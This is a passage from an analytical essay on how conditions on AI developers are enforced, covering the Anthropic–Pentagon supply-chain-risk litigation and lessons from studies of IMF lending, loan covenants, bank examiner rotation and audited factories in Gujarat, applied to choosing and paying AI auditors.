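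Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though heavy users such as the military would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order barring any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to give it.

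Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two separate statutes on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo written the day before. On 4 March the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

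### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
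| First ruling | The judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and it conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

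The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. Its April order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

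Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage. On the majority's reading, any developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, as almost all developers do, is manipulating it. The defense secretary would then choose which of them to treat as a risk.

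The wording of the statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about the designations, but not why one found unlawful retaliation and the other rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

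For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that contractors who rely on Claude for government work risk breaching their contracts, because the government "only had to win once".

### How much each side needed the other

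The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth $200 million over two years, an amount Anthropic took in about every 26 hours at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was lower in February, but even at a tenth of the third-quarter rate, the contract would have equaled about eleven days' revenue.

Anthropic stood to lose much more business from its other customers than from the contract itself. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic gave this estimate while seeking a court order, so it may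 be high.

Anthropic still refused. The refusal was public, so detection in the compliance inequality was certain, and the government clearly meant to act. Either Anthropic expected the courts to reduce the penalty, or keeping the two limits was worth billions to it. Both explanations are plausible. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left. Anthropic was less firm about at least one other safety promise, its pledge to pause development, which it dropped that same month.

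Anthropic withstood the blacklist and later raised tens of billions of dollars in its share sale. This is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. However, the designation that the appeals court upheld has been in force since March, so the company could evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business alone.

The military needed Claude for at least a while. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, and its security clearance had taken 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the models, which suggests it could not easily do so sooner. But Anthropic could not cut the department off in the meantime, because the installed models kept working without the company's involvement. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department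 move to another supplier.

Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as dangerous. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

### The terms rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Having other vendors made the Pentagon's threat to drop Anthropic more credible, just as rival funders make it easier for a developer to leave an investor.

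OpenAI's terms are harder to judge. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for the company's models, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His opinion is weak evidence because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer. He was right if the layer blocks no lawful uses, but if it blocks some, OpenAI got the department to accept a technical limit after the department had rejected Anthropic's contractual ones. The public can't tell which is true without the full contract and some knowledge of how the department uses the models.

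Under the appeals court's reasoning, a layer that blocks tasks could also count as manipulation. OpenAI is protected because the current secretary is content with the arrangement, but a later secretary might not be.

### The arguments

The government's best argument is that the public has no democratic control over Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the military does. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably object. The democratic argument would be stronger if every capable developer had the same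 limits, because a few executives could then decide national policy.

But it is an argument for buying from another supplier, not for telling unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. The department had other suppliers, and Lin stressed that it was free to use them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of ordinary procurement channels.

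Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may choose what it sells and knows best where its product fails. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes are unsafe above a certain speed should be able to say so in the contract. This argument applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly to what the law permits. A private company can refuse to take part in something legal, but it then has to accept losing the sale, which Anthropic said it would do.

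The company also argues that the ruling exposes other firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI said the measures would discourage open debate about its dangers. These are predictions by people who supported Anthropic. A better test would be whether developers include fewer restrictions in federal contracts signed after February 2026 than in earlier ones. That comparison would have to allow for the fact that Hegseth ordered officials in January, before he had punished anyone, to demand unrestricted terms.

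### Fast enforcement without capture

In this case, the government imposed its wishes on a company. That is not regulatory capture, in which an industry turns government policy to its own ends. OpenAI gained a contract, but the court record does not show that it or any other rival asked for the blacklist. Much of the industry sided with Anthropic, and the Clearinghouse's docket lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google and from four technology trade groups, including CCIA. Capture would become a serious possibility if messages showed that a competitor had urged officials to remove Anthropic from the market.

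The episode fits the prediction that an enforcer acts when it expects to gain more than it loses. The formal designations came a week after Hegseth's threat, whereas BIS took 17 months to list Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic announced its refusal, while investigators had to work out what Megaspeed was doing. Still, the Pentagon was willing to replace a model it valued. It wanted unrestricted use for itself, and Lin found that it also wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example is more useful to a buyer that negotiates with many AI companies.

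The same administration attached no penalty to the safety promises in its September accord with six companies. That was a choice, and a government that can move this quickly for its own purposes cannot blame slow procedure alone for leaving a safety condition unenforced. One dispute can't show how often governments behave this way. This one involved an unusually rich developer and a president who called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and a full-court rehearing could still change the result.

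### Oversight powers as punishment

Congress wrote the older of the two supply-chain statutes to protect military systems from foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile groups. Hegseth used it against an American company over the terms of a contract. A future official could similarly misuse a power to halt unsafe models, by finding fault with a developer that had criticised the government and overlooking the same fault in a friendly one.

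Proposals for stronger oversight need to account for this. Mehta suggests designating the largest laboratories as systemically important, as governments do with banks, and subjecting them to stricter controls. He notes that the American rules for designating financial firms grew tighter in 2023 and that officials proposed partly reversing the change in 2026, which suggests that such powers change with political cycles. Mehta's scores for a model's autonomy and reach would reduce officials' discretion but not remove it, because a hostile official could raise a score that a developer could argue down.

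Punishing disfavoured companies could also make developers less candid. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. Laws on incident reporting depend on companies admitting such dangers, and a company that expects officials to use its admissions against it will report less.

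Procedural safeguards helped less than one might expect. The older statute requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth said none were available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked for them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court in Washington nevertheless rejected Anthropic's challenge to a similar finding Hegseth had made under the other statute.

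The definition of the risk made more difference. The word "adversary" helped Anthropic in California, while "any person" and "manipulate" helped the government in Washington. A safety law could define the trigger for a sanction as something an outsider can check, such as a failed test or a missed report, and limit the sanction to the model concerned. It could also require notice and a quick hearing, with a short emergency halt for cases that can't wait. But a narrow law may miss a danger nobody foresaw, such as a kind of failure for which no test yet exists. To cover such dangers, legislators have to give officials some discretion, and the best protection against its abuse is probably a court that can suspend a penalty within weeks, as Lin did.

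## Statistical studies and experiments from lending, banking and pollution control

OpenAI, Megaspeed and Anthropic each had one dispute with one set of officials, so nobody can observe how a different enforcer would have handled the same facts. Researchers who study international loans, banks and factories can compare hundreds of cases, sometimes with a control group. None of their studies involves an AI company, but the studies test much the same predictions, which are that enforcement depends on what the condition protects, what the enforcer stands to lose, how precise the condition is and how independent the enforcer is.

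### Borrowers with powerful friends

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends in instalments to governments in financial trouble. To receive the next instalment, a government must meet economic targets, such as keeping enough foreign currency in its central bank. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to test whether the IMF enforced these conditions equally.

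When a borrower misses a target, the IMF usually stops paying without any debate. Its Executive Board, which represents member governments, then has discretion over whether to resume lending, and may relax the targets. Stone therefore measured how long each suspension lasted. He compared borrowers with different ties to the United States, France and Britain, using a statistical model that controlled for each borrower's economic policies and domestic politics.

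| Tie | Best estimate of its effect on a suspension | What the data support with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The most US aid in Africa, compared with the least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency area that France backs | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth, which Britain promotes | About a year shorter | Between two weeks and two years shorter |

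Countries that voted like France at the United Nations also had shorter suspensions. The borrower's own economic record mattered much less. A sharp fall in currency reserves made a suspension more likely, but it did not predict how long the suspension would last.

These results support the prediction about the enforcer's stake, because the IMF's leading members had something to lose by punishing a friendly government. Stone gives the example of Pakistan, whose economic management was consistently poor. It lost its IMF funding after a nuclear test and regained it in 2001 when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban.

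They also qualify the prediction about automatic penalties. The IMF's automatic suspensions seem to have worked fairly well, but politics again influenced the board's decisions about when to end them. A contract that automatically freezes a developer's funding after a missed safety test should therefore also state what the developer has to do before payments resume.

A borrower that expects a short suspension has less reason to keep its promises. Stone found evidence of this for US aid, as countries that received none stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. The estimates for French and British ties were too imprecise to show whether the same was true of them.

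The study has weaknesses. The United States did not hand out aid at random, and its allies may have differed from other countries in ways the model missed. Egypt received about $2 billion a year early in the decade, while the average for the region was $32 million, so the largest estimate in the table depends heavily on Egypt. Stone also had to infer the dates of suspensions from payment records and other publications. He discloses that an early draft gave a different result for voting with France because of an error.

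Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed later statistical research and found substantial evidence that major shareholders influence every stage, from the design of conditions to their enforcement. Stone co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on his own work. Other research has found that IMF agreements contain fewer binding conditions when a suspension would hurt banks and exporters in the creditor countries. This situation is closer to that of a cloud company that would lose sales if it halted a customer.

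Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that the IMF attached fewer conditions to its loans to countries that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Ten of the council's fifteen seats rotate among countries on two-year terms. The researchers studied these seats because winning one gives a small country a vote that larger powers want, which makes it more important for a reason other than its own economy. Countries campaign for the seats, so this was not a true experiment, but long-standing friendships between countries cannot easily explain the result. The study measured the number of conditions and provides little evidence about how strictly the IMF enforces them.

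Stone concludes that the IMF should have more independence from its members. An older theory, from the economist Roland Vaubel, blamed weak enforcement on the IMF itself, because lending justifies its budget. If that were right, the IMF should have been strictest with the countries its shareholders cared about most, because the shareholders would have watched those loans closely. Stone found the opposite, but his data come from an IMF that its members controlled, so they can't show that a more independent one would be strict. Making an AI agency more independent would help if ministers were protecting developers, but could do harm if the agency's staff were hoping for jobs in the industry.

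Frontier developers resemble the favoured borrowers in that governments value them for reasons unrelated to whether they keep their promises, such as competition with China. The IMF could be strict with the many borrowers that no great power cared much about, but there may be no such group among frontier developers.

### Broken promises in loan contracts

Private lenders write similar promises, called covenants, into loans to companies. A covenant might cap a company's debt at four times its annual earnings. If the company breaks it, the lender can usually demand early repayment, even if the company has never missed a payment.

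In a 2008 study, Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared companies just over the financial limits in their loan covenants with companies just under them. A company with debt of 4.1 times its earnings may have broken a covenant that a company at 3.9 has not, although the two are otherwise much alike. If their behavior differs greatly, the likely reason is the power that a breach gives the lender. Chava and Roberts found that companies cut their investment sharply after a breach, especially where the lender had more reason to worry about how managers would use the money. However, a company near the limit may adjust its accounts to stay under it, which casts some doubt on the method.

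In 2012, Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi found that companies also tended to make fewer acquisitions, borrow less and replace their chief executives more often after a breach. Lenders rarely called in the whole loan. They more often waived the breach in return for concessions such as a higher interest rate or a tighter limit.

So a waiver can be a form of enforcement. An investor that excused a missed safety test might have stopped enforcing the condition, or it might have obtained a later release date in exchange. Anyone counting waivers in AI contracts would need to know what, if anything, the developer gave in return.

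The covenant studies partly support the prediction that funders enforce commercial conditions more often than safety conditions. They show that lenders act on precise financial promises that protect their own money. The loans contained no comparable promises to protect third parties, so the studies can't test whether lenders would enforce those less often.

Lenders also have different motives from the shareholders who provide much of the money for frontier AI. Suppose a rushed release could either double a developer's value or ruin it. A shareholder may like the gamble, but a lender gets back only its loan and interest if the release succeeds, and could lose the whole loan if it fails. Lenders may therefore be stricter than shareholders about dangers to the company itself.

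### Two examiners for the same bank

Banks in the United States can partly choose their regulator by taking a state or national charter. This makes it hard to tell whether a regulator is strict, because one that gives twice as many bad ratings as another may have higher standards or may oversee worse banks.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a 1994 law that Congress passed to reduce paperwork. Under the resulting rules, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, and each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The federal examiner comes from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

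The rotation isolates the examiner's effect because the schedule determines which examiner comes next. A bank cannot ask for the lenient examiner after a bad year, and a strict examiner cannot pick out weak banks. Any one bank may happen to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrive, but these differences should even out over thousands of inspections. If the same banks still receive consistently different ratings from the two groups of examiners, the difference must come from the examiners or from how banks behave when they expect one group rather than the other.

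Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers. The study covers ratings from 1996 to 2010. If federal and state examiners had been equally strict, each would have made about half the downgrades. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of them, and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they reversed some federal decisions.

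The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. This fits the prediction that precise conditions hold up better than vague ones. Two officials calculating a bank's capital ratio should get the same number, but they can disagree about whether its managers are competent. A regulator judging whether a developer's safeguards are "reasonable" has similar room for judgement.

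Under the stricter federal examiners, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits. These effects were modest, and some began before the federal inspection, probably because banks were preparing their books for it. An AI developer could likewise prepare for a test if it knew the date in advance.

State examiners were more lenient with banks than federal examiners, although both applied identical rules and neither owned shares in the banks. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of this leniency than any other factor. State regulators seem to have feared that strictness would hurt the local economy. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation.

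In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had put it differently, writing that capture by local industry could explain some of the differences between states. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state regulators, sent them comments in March 2012 (CSBS, 2012). They thanked it for feedback in the 2013 version, but this doesn't show that the comments changed their view. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because a regulator that is lenient with a bank to protect local jobs can look the same in the data as one that is lenient because bankers asked.

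The evidence that leniency does damage is weaker than the evidence that it exists. States with softer regulators had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government rescue money. But soft and strict regulators were not assigned to states by rotation, so a poor local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

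The sample also leaves out banks that were already in trouble, because only banks with one of the two best ratings could join the rotation. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that one of the researchers, Amit Seru, said the results held when they added banks with the worst ratings.

The study supports the prediction about stakes, if jobs and tax revenue count as a stake. It tests the prediction about independent enforcers less cleanly, because state examiners also had fewer resources. Federal regulators could be strict with a small bank in Ohio because the national economy did not depend on it. The economy depends far more on Nvidia, so the study does not show that federal governments would be stricter regulators of AI.

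AI evaluators could run a better comparison than the bank rotation because a developer can give two evaluators identical copies of a model in the same week, while a bank changes between inspections. If a government institute and an auditor hired by the developer ran the same tests on every new model, a consistent difference in their verdicts would suggest that the evaluators were the cause. There are few frontier developers, so collecting enough results would still take several years of releases.

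### Factory audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should hire an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had ordered yearly environmental audits of the most polluting factories. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

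The old system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

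| | Plants under the old system | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from the common pool |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings truly within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60%, a difference that could be chance |

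In repeat measurements at plants under the old system, only 19 per cent of particle readings were just under the limit and 59 per cent were above it. Auditors had reported 7 per cent above it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the new terms of their work, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This strongly supports the prediction that enforcers without a stake are stricter, although auditors supply information and don't punish anyone.

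Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, citing the plants' long records of violations.

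Pollution fell while the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the regulator seldom threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where it was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from honest audits, and they cleaned up most. In the compliance inequality, better audits raised the chance of detection, but plants responded mainly where punishment was also likely.

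The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no control group for the bonus alone. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the engineers who checked their work might eventually collude. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

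### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own external auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The Gujarat results suggest that professional qualifications and the threat of losing a licence may not keep such auditors honest. They support having someone else assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, with a second team repeating some of the tests. If six companies each released four models a year, checking a fifth of the audits would mean about five repeat audits a year.

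An auditor may take months to understand a frontier developer's systems, so randomly choosing a new auditor every year would waste much of what the last one learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like this. The rules would also have to forbid auditors from selling consulting services to the developers they audit, or impose a long delay before they could, because an auditor hoping for that work would still have a reason to please the developer.

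The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong, whereas two teams testing a model may look for different dangers. If an auditor earned more for agreeing with the second team, it might leave out an unusual danger that the other team was likely to miss. A safer bonus would reward agreement only on tests that both teams could repeat exactly, and pay separately for new problems that others could confirm.

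Large audit firms with valuable reputations might behave better than the small ones in Gujarat. The researchers accept that each auditor has more reason to protect its name in a market with a few well-known ones, but they cite failures in American financial auditing and credit rating as evidence that reputation isn't enough. Outsiders can check whether the fee a developer pays its auditor would cover the staff and compute for the promised tests. If it wouldn't, the auditor is probably skipping some of them.

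Honest audits also need someone willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so plant owners knew a bad report could close them down. The Accord has no penalties, so a bad audit would worry a developer only if customers, insurers or a state attorney general learned of the findings.
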